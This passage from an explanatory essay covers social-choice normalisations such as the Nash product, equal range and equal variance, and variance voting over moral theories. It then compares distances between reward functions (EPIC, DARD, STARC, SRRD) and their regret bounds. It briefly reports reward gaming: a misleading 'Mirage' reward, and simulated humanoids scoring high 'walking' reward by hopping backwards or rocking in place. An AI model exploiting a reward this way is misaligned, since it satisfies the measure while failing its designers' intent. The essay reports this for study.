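where r is a reference outcome. John Nash introduced it in 1950 to predict what two bargainers would agree on, with r as the result of failing to agree. In 1979 the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura gave axioms for using it to rank outcomes for a whole society, with a reference outcome that is bad for everyone. In the example, E is the worst outcome for both P and Q, so their utilities are already gains over it. C wins with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

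Tripling Q's utilities triples every product, so the ranking stays the same. The utilities therefore don't need a common unit, but they need a zero, and subtracting the utility of the reference outcome sets it. Everyone must also gain relative to that outcome, because losses of 2 and 3 multiply to 6, just as gains of 2 and 3 do.

The argument for the product resembles the earlier proof that unit comparability leads to the sum, with multiplication in place of addition. For example, gains of (2, 2) and (1, 4) have the same product. If each person's unit is arbitrary, doubling the first person's gains doesn't change the ranking, and it gives (4, 2) and (2, 4). These are the same numbers with the names swapped, so anonymity makes them tie, and the original pair must tie too. The same argument works for any two options with equal products. The rule avoids Arrow's impossibility because it can use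 each person's utility for the reference outcome as well as their utilities for the two options being ranked.

Without a common unit, the rule compares proportional changes in people's gains, so doubling one person's gain exactly offsets halving another's. This has odd consequences when one gain is tiny. If P's gain falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and Q's rises from 0.001 to 0.0021, the product of their gains goes up, even though P has lost a quarter of P's scale and Q has gained only about a thousandth of Q's.

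The product also ranks lotteries in a way that Harsanyi's axioms rule out. Tossing a coin between A and B gives P an expected utility of 0.55 and Q 0.5, for a product of 0.275, which is higher than the product from getting A, B or C for certain. A society that satisfies Harsanyi's axioms never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, but Diamond thought a fair society sometimes should.

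One can avoid this by calculating the product for each possible result and then averaging. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) do this in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, using the geometric mean (the nth root of the product) to train a system that serves several users. They chose the Nash rule partly because developers don't have to tune the scale of each user's reward. Their version ranks the coin toss below C because one of the toss's two results leaves Q with nothing. But P prefers the toss to C and Q is indifferent, so choosing C violates strong Pareto.

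Scale invariance is useful to engineers who want to know how much a system loses when its users act selfishly. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which is the highest achievable welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own action. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) shows that if welfare is the sum of the players' utilities, the price of anarchy depends on the units used for each player's utility. A prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs reproduces the paper's numbers.

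| | Both cooperate | Only player 2 cooperates | Only player 1 cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs to players 1 and 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Sum | **6** | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum, player 1's payoffs tripled | 12 | **13** | 7 | 8 |
| Product | **9** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Product, player 1's payoffs tripled | **27** | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to defect, and tripling player 1's payoffs doesn't change that. But the price of anarchy rises from 6/4 (1.5) to 13/8 (1.625). The outcome with the highest total payoff also changes, from mutual cooperation to player 1 defecting while player 2 cooperates. The ratio of products is 9/4 in both cases. Shilov and colleagues warn that engineers who design tolls or incentives to minimise the price of anarchy may get a design that depends on the units they happened to use.

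The ratio of products still depends on the reference outcome. If the fallback were worth 1 less to each player, every gain would be 1 larger, and the ratio would fall from 9/4 to 16/9.

### The menu, the measure and the reference outcome

Deleting D and E from the first example shows how much these rules depend on which options are included, even though neither was selected under any of the three conventions. P's worst option is now B, so P's utilities for A, B and C become 1, 0 and 0.44, while Q's remain 0, 1 and 0.5. Under equal range, A and B now tie at 1. Under equal variance, with the standard deviations recalculated over the three remaining options, the choice switches from A to B by a tiny margin. The Nash product is still highest for C, whether the reference outcome stays at E or moves to each person's new worst option.

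With only two options, though, the product can't separate them if P and Q disagree about which is better and each person's zero is set at their worst option. Each option is then one person's worst, so both have a product of 0. The reference outcome therefore has to come from outside the menu.

Normalising separately for each menu can also produce cycles. When only two options are available, equal range and equal variance both reduce to majority voting, because they give everyone the same gap between the better option and the worse one. They can therefore produce the same cycles as majority voting.

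Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend normalising once, over all the choices a person might face. This removes the cycles and allows some decisions to matter more to one person than to another. It also makes the rule hard to apply, since few people know where a given option lies among all those they might ever have. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want to describe which choice is correct rather than give a method for finding it.

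A large menu creates a further problem for equal variance, because someone has to decide how much each option counts towards the average. In the example, all five count equally. If P starts to distinguish two versions of A that both people value exactly as before, P's standard deviation rises from 0.387 to 0.435, and A, P's favourite, loses to B because P described it in more detail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting options by the decision-maker's "fundamental prior", the probabilities the person assigns before learning anything about the world. These may differ between people, so a group would have to agree on one set. Equal range doesn't have this problem, since copying an option changes neither the highest utility nor the lowest, but a single extreme option can change everyone's influence.

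With the Nash product, the difficulty is that the result depends on the reference outcome. If P would be at 0 and Q at −1 without an agreement, each of Q's gains is 1 larger, and A wins with a product of 1 × 1 = 1. If P would be at −1 and Q at 0, B wins with 1.1 × 1 = 1.1. In both cases, the person with more to lose from disagreement ends up with less. That may be a good prediction of how bargaining turns out, but it is a poor reason to call the result fair, especially if an injustice caused that person's bad fallback.

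### Moral theories in reinforcement learning

Equal variance has been more than a proposal in philosophy since Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, used it to train simple AI systems to act on several moral theories at once. Each theory i has a credence Cᵢ, the probability that it is correct, and rates every step the system takes. Let Gᵢ(s, a) be the total rating that the system can expect from theory i if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. Under their method, variance voting, the system takes the action that maximises

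Σᵢ Cᵢ · (Gᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ(s) is the average of Gᵢ over the actions available in s. They calculate the variance across actions in each state, average it over the states the system encounters, and take the square root to get σᵢ. Averaging over states means that a theory has more influence in states where it has more at stake.

They tested the method in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the system can divert it to hit one person instead. Utilitarianism rates an outcome by the number of people harmed, while deontology counts only the harm that the system causes by acting. Multiplying all of deontology's ratings by ten changed what the system did when it maximised a plain credence-weighted sum, but not when it used variance voting.

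Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action that both theories rated worst, utilitarianism at −300 and deontology at −10. The system never chose it, but adding it made the system less willing to divert the trolley. A single decision with X = 5 shows why. Without doomsday, utilitarianism rates diverting the trolley (one death) at −1 and not diverting it (five deaths) at −5, while deontology rates them at −1 and 0. Each theory's ratings are two standard deviations apart. Adding doomsday increases the standard deviation to 140 for utilitarianism and 4.5 for deontology, so utilitarianism's gap of 4 is now 0.03 standard deviations and deontology's gap of 1 is 0.22. Deontology therefore has nearly eight times as much influence on whether to divert the trolley.

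In this case, a programmer could delete doomsday before calculating the variance, since both theories rank it last. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this fix would extend to more complicated cases. Training also makes the unit unstable, because the variances depend on the states the system encounters, those states depend on its policy, and the policy depends on the variances. The variances settled down in their experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman also constructed an example in which this would never happen. The experiments used toy problems with one training run per variant, so they don't show how well variance voting would work in a realistic system. The effect of doomsday, though, follows from the formula rather than from the experiments.

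### Misreporting

Ecoffet and Lehman compared variance voting with a method in which each theory gets an equal budget of votes and a separate network learns to cast them to the theory's advantage. (They call it Nash voting, after the Nash equilibrium. It is unrelated to the Nash product.) When there was only one decision to make, both networks used their whole budget on their preferred action, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. When there was a compromise option, Nash voting almost never chose it, although variance voting did when the credences were close. Variance voting avoids strategic behaviour because the program calculates each theory's votes directly from its ratings.

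Under all three conventions, people can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their utilities. In the five-option example, B wins under equal range, and P gets only 0.1. If P claims to like C as much as A, C's total rises to 1.5, so C wins and P gets 0.5. Under equal variance, A wins and Q gets nothing. If Q pretends to care only about B, Q's standard deviation falls from 0.447 to 0.4, so Q's gap between A and B counts for more and B wins. Under the Nash product, C wins, but Q can get B by claiming that C is worthless to Q.

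Stuart Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that every normalisation satisfying the Pareto condition is vulnerable to lying unless it has a dictator. The lies in the example require P and Q each to know roughly what the other will report. In a large group whose members know little about one another, it is harder to work out which lie would help. But under equal range, some simple exaggerations are likely to help even without that knowledge. With two serious candidates, for example, a voter who rates one at 1 and the other at 0 has more effect on the result than someone who honestly rates them 0.7 and 0.4.

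### Equal concern or equal influence

Pearce's kindergarten example shows that giving people equal influence can mean showing them unequal concern. The choice is between an extra toy for each of four healthy children and medical treatment for a fifth child, who is sick. If we normalise over these two options alone, each child's preferred option is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, so the toys win by 4 to 1. If we normalise over everything that could happen to the children, an extra toy might be worth a thousandth of each healthy child's range and the treatment most of the sick child's range, so the treatment would win easily.

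Widening the menu therefore removes the worst results of equal range, but it doesn't show that the full ranges matter equally. One person might find the best and worst lives imaginable only mildly different, while another finds the best ecstatic and the worst unbearable. Equal range gives both people the same scale, and equal variance might do the same if their utility distributions have the same shape.

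Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three ways to understand a normalisation. It could be a claim that people's ranges or variances really are equal. It could be a fair procedure that deliberately ignores known differences, for instance to stop a "utility monster", someone with enormously strong preferences, from deciding everything. Or it could be a way to reach an agreement when there is no fact about how the scales compare. They don't choose between these, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how moral theories really compare.

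The first reading needs evidence that neither preferences nor the formula supplies. The other two resemble the case for giving each citizen one vote. Most people accept that rule without believing that every voter has the same amount at stake, and they also accept constitutional rights and courts to protect people who have much more at stake than the majority. A group that uses equal range or equal variance as its only rule has no such protection. The analogy is weaker for moral theories, because it isn't clear that anyone can treat a theory unfairly. If a theory implies that a decision has low stakes, there is little reason to give it more influence just to make its influence equal to that of other theories.

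### Conventions as choices of unit

For preferences over lotteries, Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's weighted sum, equal range and the Nash product all add up utilities with a common unit, and differ only in which change serves as the unit.

For a weighted sum, the unit is a fixed shift of probability from some outcomes to others, like the shifts between cash prizes that gave Ann and Ben different weights. In the five-option example, using a shift from E to C as the unit gives P and Q equal weights, and B wins. If the unit is a shift from E to B, P gets ten times Q's weight, and A wins. Equal range uses a shift from the worst outcome to the best. Caradonna and Raines assume that the outcomes are sums of money and that everyone prefers more, so everyone agrees on the worst and best outcomes. P and Q disagree about the best outcome, so no single shift runs from worst to best for both.

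For the Nash product, the unit is a proportional change. If the probability of every outcome in a lottery except the worst rises by 1 per cent, and the probability of the worst falls to compensate, everyone's gain over the worst outcome rises by 1 per cent. A gain of 0.5 rises by 0.005 and a gain of 0.2 by 0.002, but their logarithms rise by the same amount. The logarithms therefore have a common unit, and adding them gives the same ranking as multiplying the gains.

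Caradonna and Raines also prove that if people's preferences are varied enough, these two kinds of change and their combinations are the only possible units. The combinations include Nash products in which each person's reference utility is below the utility of their worst outcome. The lower these reference utilities are, the more the product behaves like a weighted sum. If P's and Q's are both −100, for instance, the products for A, B and C are 10,100, 10,110.1 and 10,100.25, so B wins, as it does under equal range.

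This result shows that few functions other than expected utilities and their logarithms could share a unit, which answers the complaint that choosing these two from the many functions representing the same preferences is arbitrary. It gives no reason to prefer one unit to another. Choosing the Nash product over equal range means deciding that a 1 per cent increase in what people gain matters equally to everyone, rather than a one-point move along the scale from their worst outcome to their best. For P and Q, that decision alone changes the choice from B to C.

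## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Normalising reward functions to measure the distance between them is less controversial than normalising different people's utilities to add them up, because it needs no comparison between people. Engineers who learn a reward function from human judgments want to know how close it is to the function they were trying to learn. Two functions can look very different merely because their units differ, so a good measure of distance ignores differences in units.

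Engineers can also test a learned reward function by training a system on it and scoring the system's behaviour with the true function. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out several problems. Training takes a lot of computation, and bad behaviour may come from the training rather than the reward function. Good behaviour can also hide errors in the learned function. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks A first, C second and B last. The system goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

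### Why plain numerical distance fails

In a finite environment, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each possible step. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why the straight-line distance between two such lists (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) is a poor way to compare reward functions. Multiplying a function R by 100 changes no preference, but R and 100R can be very far apart. For a tiny positive number ε, εR and −εR are close together, yet every preference under one is reversed under the other.

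Suppose a system has one state and three actions, and R₁ gives the actions rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying R₁ by 100 and adding 5 gives R₂ = (5, 105, 205), which represents exactly the same preferences. R₃ = (0, 1, 10) puts the actions in the same order but spaces them differently. The straight-line distance from R₁ is 228 for R₂ and only 8 for R₃. Dividing R₁ by 100 gives (0, 0.01, 0.02), which is only 0.04 away from its own negative.

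### Changes that preserve the ordering of policies

To define a distance that ignores the differences that don't matter, we need a complete list of them. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when one can be turned into the other by positive scaling, potential shaping and a kind of redistribution of reward between possible next states.

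Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which multiplies every policy's expected return by that number too.

Potential shaping gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose γ is 0.9, a doorway has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has a potential of 0. Entering the doorway adds 0.9·10 = 9 to the reward. Leaving it on the next step subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9, so the two changes cancel. Over a complete run, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence. Engineers use shaping to reward a system for progress toward a distant goal.

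Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case in which every state has the potential c/(γ − 1). But if the task can end early, adding a constant can change preferences, as in the earlier example.

Redistribution applies when chance decides where an action leads. If an action is followed by a fair coin toss, a reward of 6 for heads and 0 for tails has the same expected value as 3 for each, or as 0 for heads and 6 for tails. A policy determines the action but not how the coin lands, so its average reward is the same in all three cases. Someone who could choose the outcome of the toss would have different preferences under each function, but no policy in this environment can make that choice. Redistribution therefore preserves the ordering of policies but not preferences over all lotteries. It also depends on the environment, since a biased coin would give the three functions different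 expected values.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first distance that compares reward functions directly and ignores both scale and shaping. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each function with a version that is the same however much shaping anyone has added:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

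S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions, and E is the average over these draws. To see why the formula works, let m be the average potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. It adds γm − Φ(s) to the average reward for leaving s, so subtracting that average cancels the −Φ(s). It adds γm − Φ(s′) to the average reward for leaving s′, so adding γ times that average cancels the γΦ(s′). The shaping that remains is a constant, which the last term cancels.

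The next step is to calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two resulting functions over a random sample of steps. Correlation ignores the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so it has the variance normalisation from the previous section built in. EPIC turns it into a distance with the formula

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This is 0 for perfectly correlated functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

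The three-action example has only one state, so the first step only subtracts each function's average reward. R₁ becomes (−1, 0, 1) and R₃ becomes (−3.67, −2.67, 6.33). Their correlation is about 0.91, which gives a distance of about 0.21.

| Reward functions | Straight-line distance | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) and (5, 105, 205) | 228 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 10) | 8 | 0.21 |
| (0, 0.01, 0.02) and (0, −0.01, −0.02) | 0.04 | 1 |

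The calculation is almost as short when rewards depend only on the system's current state. Most of the terms then cancel, leaving γ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026), which predicts how far a system has progressed towards a goal, therefore uses a version of EPIC that needs only the correlation between predicted and true rewards.

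### Why the same order is not enough

R₁ and R₃ rank the three actions identically, but the distance between them isn't 0 because they rank lotteries differently. Suppose the system can either take the second action or accept a gamble that gives the result of the third action 30 per cent of the time and the result of the first action otherwise. Under R₁, the gamble is worth 0.3·2 = 0.6, which is less than the 1 the system would get from the second action. Under R₃, the gamble is worth 0.3·10 = 3, so it's the better option. The two functions disagree about the gamble whenever the chance of the best result is between 10 and 50 per cent.

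Rewards are therefore cardinal here, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, so the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter. A system that simply picks one of the three actions would pick the third under either function. But most environments involve chance, and a policy can be random too, so a function that gets the order right can still lead to bad decisions.

This makes the distance sensitive to how engineers turn people's choices into rewards. In the earlier example of annotators' choices, the larger gap was 4 times the smaller one with logistic noise and about 3.4 times with normal noise. If these are the gaps between three responses, the rewards are (0, 1, 5) or about (0, 1, 4.4). The EPIC distance between these two sets of rewards is about 0.014, although both came from the same choices. This distance is small, but it shows that assumptions about noise may account for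 some of the distance between two learned functions.

Anyone who trusts only the order can use a different measure. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's rankings of courses of events with the rankings a reward function gives. As *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) sets it out, the coefficient is

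(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P counts the pairs on which the two rankings agree, Q the pairs on which they disagree, and X₀ and Y₀ the pairs that only one of them treats as tied. It runs from −1 to 1, and neither potential shaping nor positive scaling affects it. If someone ranks the three actions as R₁ does, both R₁ and R₃ score a perfect 1. The coefficient has the advantage that people can supply rankings without anyone knowing the true rewards. But it can only detect the disagreement between R₁ and R₃ if some of the comparisons involve gambles.

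### Steps that cannot happen

EPIC pairs states at random, so its averages include steps that are impossible in the environment at hand. Gleave and colleagues did this deliberately, because a system might later work in an environment where those steps are possible. Their example is two reward functions for a small grid with a cliff. If the system never slips, the same policy is best under both functions. If it sometimes slips, staying away from the edge is worth a small penalty under one function but not under the other. Someone who tested both functions on a grid without slipping would conclude that they were equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

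The drawback is that nobody trains a reward function on impossible steps. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, use the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A neural network will return some reward for this, but the number will be more or less arbitrary because nothing similar appeared in its training data. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment:

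C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state that the system could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC. In simulations of several agents navigating and of a robot arm, DARD was much better than EPIC at predicting the performance of trained systems when the reward functions were learned.

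DARD doesn't avoid impossible steps completely. Its last term uses the reward for moving from S′ to S″, but S″ can follow s′ and might not be able to follow S′. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment with three states that are visited in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two reward functions give 0 for every step in the cycle and differ only on steps that can't happen. Every policy therefore earns 0 under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

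### STARC

Skalse and colleagues wanted a distance that is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment. EPIC and DARD remove differences in scale and shaping but not in redistribution, so they can give a distance above 0 to two functions that rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues therefore proposed a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison).

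A STARC distance also has three steps. A linear function c removes both shaping and redistribution. A norm n, which measures the overall size of a reward function, then gives the scale, and dividing by it produces

s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R)).

If c(R) is zero everywhere, it stays as it is. Finally, a metric m measures the distance between s(R₁) and s(R₂). Engineers can choose c, n and m from many options. For example, n could be the square root of the sum of squared rewards, or the difference in return between the best and worst policies.

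The easiest choice of c to calculate is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is drawn from the states that action a can lead to from s, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The formula has a simple interpretation. It gives the advantage of taking action a now and following the fixed policy afterwards, compared with following the fixed policy from the start. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. Shaping changes V(s) by −Φ(s), which exactly offsets what it adds to the reward.

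With one state and random actions, this again just subtracts the average reward. If both n and m use squared differences, the STARC distance between R₁ and R₃ is about 0.43. This is twice the EPIC distance because EPIC halves the result to keep it between 0 and 1.

### Bounds on regret

A distance is useful if it shows how much can go wrong when a system uses one reward function in place of another. Regret is the return lost, by the true function, when another function selects the policy. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true function R, and suppose that π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under another function R̂. Skalse and colleagues prove that for each STARC distance d there is a constant U such that

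J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂),

where max J and min J are the returns of the best and worst policies. They also prove a lower bound. There is a positive constant L such that, for some policies of this kind, the loss is at least L · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂). A small distance therefore guarantees a small worst-case regret, and a large one guarantees that some choice between policies would go badly wrong.

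The upper bound holds because small differences in reward add up to a limited difference in return. Suppose that after the first two steps, R and R̂ differ by at most 0.01 at any time step, and γ is 0.9. Any policy's returns under the two functions then differ by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. If π₂ is at least as good as π₁ under R̂, it can be worse under R by at most 0.2, because each policy's return can change by up to 0.1 between the two functions.

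The lower bound is easier to picture. If return under R and return under R̂ increase fastest in different directions in the space of policies, a policy can change in a way that keeps its return under R̂ constant but lowers its return under R. The greater the angle between the two directions, the faster the return under R falls.

R₁ and R₃ show how large the loss can be. Under R₃, taking the second action for certain is as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the third action and a 90 per cent chance of the first, because both are worth 1. Under R₁, the certain choice is worth 1 and the gamble 0.2. The loss of 0.8 is 40 per cent of the gap of 2 between R₁'s best and worst actions, and no other pair of policies gives a larger loss. The ratio of this regret to the STARC distance is 0.4/0.43, or 0.93. For R₁ and its negative, the worst regret is 100 per cent and the distance is 2, so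 the ratio is 0.5. The theorems guarantee that such ratios stay between fixed limits in any one environment, but the distance is still not a percentage of lost return.

Regret has to be divided by something, because its size depends on the unit of reward. Losing 4 units is a disaster if the best and worst policies differ by 5, and trivial if they differ by 5,000. Skalse and colleagues therefore divide by the range of the true function's returns. Gleave and colleagues had proved a bound for EPIC that uses the typical size of the rewards instead:

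regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ).

The bound compares only the best policies for the two functions. ‖R‖ is the root mean square of the true rewards, and K accounts for steps that are more common under those policies than in the sample. The bound can be very loose. With γ at 0.9 and actions sampled evenly, it allows a regret of over 130 for using R₃ instead of R₁. The best and worst policies differ by only 20 in return, and the actual regret is 0 because the third action is best under both functions.

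More seriously, rewards can be large even when little depends on the policy. Suppose a fair coin toss follows every action. One function gives 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and another gives 0 for left and 1 for right. Both also give 100 for heads and −100 for tails. No policy can influence the coin, so the two functions rank all policies in opposite orders, and optimizing one gives the worst policy under the other. But nearly all the variation in reward comes from the coin, so their EPIC distance is only 0.005. STARC averages over the toss first, which leaves only the rewards for going left and right, so the STARC distance is the maximum possible. Increasing the irrelevant rewards can bring the EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 0, which is why no bound relative to the range of returns holds for EPIC.

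A defender of EPIC could answer that the two functions are similar, because they would agree about almost everything if the system later found a way to influence the coin. EPIC doesn't depend on how the environment works, and Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance with this property could guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. In an environment where actions have no effect, all policies do equally well, so regret is always 0 however different the reward functions are.

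That defence doesn't cover every case. Skalse and colleagues describe two functions that reward only one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the system stays where it is and a small positive amount if it moves to another state, and the second swaps these rewards. Both functions rank policies by how often they take that action, with earlier occasions counting for more. They therefore give the same ranking in every environment, but their EPIC distance is positive. When engineers know how the environment works, STARC makes the more useful comparison. When they expect it to change in unknown ways, EPIC's wider comparison has some value, provided the reward functions give sensible numbers for steps nobody has seen.

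### How well the distances predict regret

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated point that has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained systems on four learned reward functions and on one called Mirage, which they designed to make the distances misleading. Mirage is the same as the true function except that it gives an even larger reward at a spot far from the goal. The table shows the EPIC distance of each function from the true one, for steps sampled from a random policy and from a mixture of a random and an expert policy.

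| Reward function used in training | Distance, random policy | Distance, mixture | Return by the true function |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
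| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The distances separate the good learned functions from the bad ones, including when the systems trained in a second maze with the wall moved. With samples from a random policy, Mirage looks better than any of the learned functions because the policy rarely reaches the misleading spot. But a system trained on Mirage goes straight to that spot and does almost as badly as any. Sampling from the mixture covers more of the maze and reveals the problem. Gleave and colleagues note that every method that tests a reward function without looking inside it has this weakness, because it can't detect errors on steps it never samples.

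Skalse and colleagues compared many more distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They found the best and worst policies for each function and measured regret in both directions as a share of the range of returns. Most pairs of random functions are nearly unrelated, so they also generated intermediate functions, moving from one to the other in 16 steps, to cover a range of distances. The table gives the correlation between distance and regret when both the scaling and the final distance use squared differences, and when the scaling step is left out.

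| Method of removing shaping | Correlation with regret | Without the scaling step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.304 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.122 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.125 |
| STARC | **0.856** | 0.146 |

STARC predicted regret best, but normalisation made a much bigger difference than the method of removing shaping. Part of that difference comes from the experiment's design, which multiplied about 70 per cent of the random functions by a random number between 0 and 10. But learned rewards often differ in scale, and the result confirms that a distance has to account for this. The pairs came from only 192 environments, and the experiment measured regret only for the best policies, so the exact correlations might not hold in realistic tasks.

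The choice of norm also mattered. Using absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and all its normalised versions scored between 0.71 and 0.87. EPIC was less robust, and its correlation fell to 0.052 with one pairing that used different norms for scaling and measuring.

Calculating a STARC distance exactly is practical only in small environments. Skalse and colleagues estimated it by sampling in Reacher, a simulation of a robot arm reaching for a target. They compared the true reward function with four others, on a scale where 0 means full agreement, about 1.41 means no relation and 2 means complete opposition.

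| Function compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The true function with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A version with a second, less valuable target | 1.26 |
| A random function | 1.38 |
| The negative of the true function | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the first distance should be 0, because shaping doesn't change any preferences. Skalse and colleagues think this probably happens because the calculation adds up absolute differences, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. An engineer can still use the estimates to pick the closest of several functions, but not to judge whether a function is close enough to be safe, because even a perfect function might come out at 0.9.

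Engineers still use EPIC to check learned rewards. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes models that judge a robot's progress from images. This brought their rewards closer to the true rewards, as measured by EPIC, and robots trained on those rewards also learned faster.

But training also depends on how easy a reward function is to learn from, not just on the preferences it expresses. An engineer writing a reward for pressing a button might add rewards for reaching towards it and lining up with it. These can help a system learn the task even if they aren't potential shaping and therefore increase the distance. Even at a distance of 0, one function may be much easier to learn from than another. The regret bounds concern which policies are better, not whether training will find them.

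The function supplied with a task can also be a poor standard. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares ways of using language models to write and revise reward functions, found that simulated humanoids could earn high rewards for "walking" by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. A model-written function that rewarded normal walking might be further from the supplied function but closer to what the designers wanted.

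### Sparse data

Engineers often know the rewards for only a small fraction of all steps. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 possible pairs of starting cell and destination for each action, but a system that can only move to a neighbouring cell will experience fewer than 400 different steps. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that these missing rewards can stop EPIC from removing shaping properly.

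The problem comes from the averages in EPIC's formula. The usual estimate adds up the sampled rewards and divides by the number in a complete set, so a missing reward counts as 0. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested this estimate with eight states, an unshaped reward of 1 for every step, and random potentials of up to 20. EPIC should turn every shaped version into the same function. It did so with all steps available, but with a third of them missing, the result for one step varied with a standard deviation of 2.84. With 77 per cent missing, the standard deviation was 7.36, more than seven times the original reward.

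Their own distance, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance or SRRD, uses more averages:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ and S₂ are the states that can follow s′ and s, respectively. S₃ covers all the starting states in the sample, and S₄ covers the states that follow them. If these groups have different average potentials, the first four terms don't remove all the shaping. The other four terms cancel the rest, using S₅ and S₆, the states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. Most of the averages involve steps that the system can take, and the sample is more likely to contain those steps.

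Nyanhongo and colleagues prove limits on how much shaping can remain, assuming that gaps in the data affect only the averages over less natural steps. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the limit is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. These are worst cases, so SRRD isn't necessarily more accurate on any particular dataset. The error measure also divides by the number of terms in each formula, which favours SRRD because it has eight terms and the others have four.

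The experiments are stronger evidence for SRRD. Nyanhongo and colleagues took equivalent reward functions on a 20 by 20 grid, added heavy shaping, and sampled steps from each. Because the functions were equivalent, the distance should have been 0. SRRD came close to 0 with much less data than EPIC or DARD. When the system could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation without any removal of shaping. SRRD also remained ahead when they used unbiased estimates of the averages or filled in missing rewards by regression.

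They then used the distances to identify which of several agents had produced a reward function, by finding the most similar functions among labelled examples. The tests covered seven domains, including the video game StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. In StarCraft II, with the game's own scores as rewards, SRRD identified the correct agent 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.4 per cent for EPIC and 69.5 per cent for DARD. The advantage was smaller for rewards learned from behaviour, which may differ in ways that none of these methods remove.

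Nyanhongo and colleagues didn't include STARC in these comparisons. They object that it requires an estimate of V, which can take nearly as much computation as the training that a distance is meant to avoid. The objection is fair when the aim is to check many functions quickly. But SRRD doesn't remove redistribution, so a large reward for something outside the system's control can still hide a disagreement about everything the system does control.

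### Preferences without stakes

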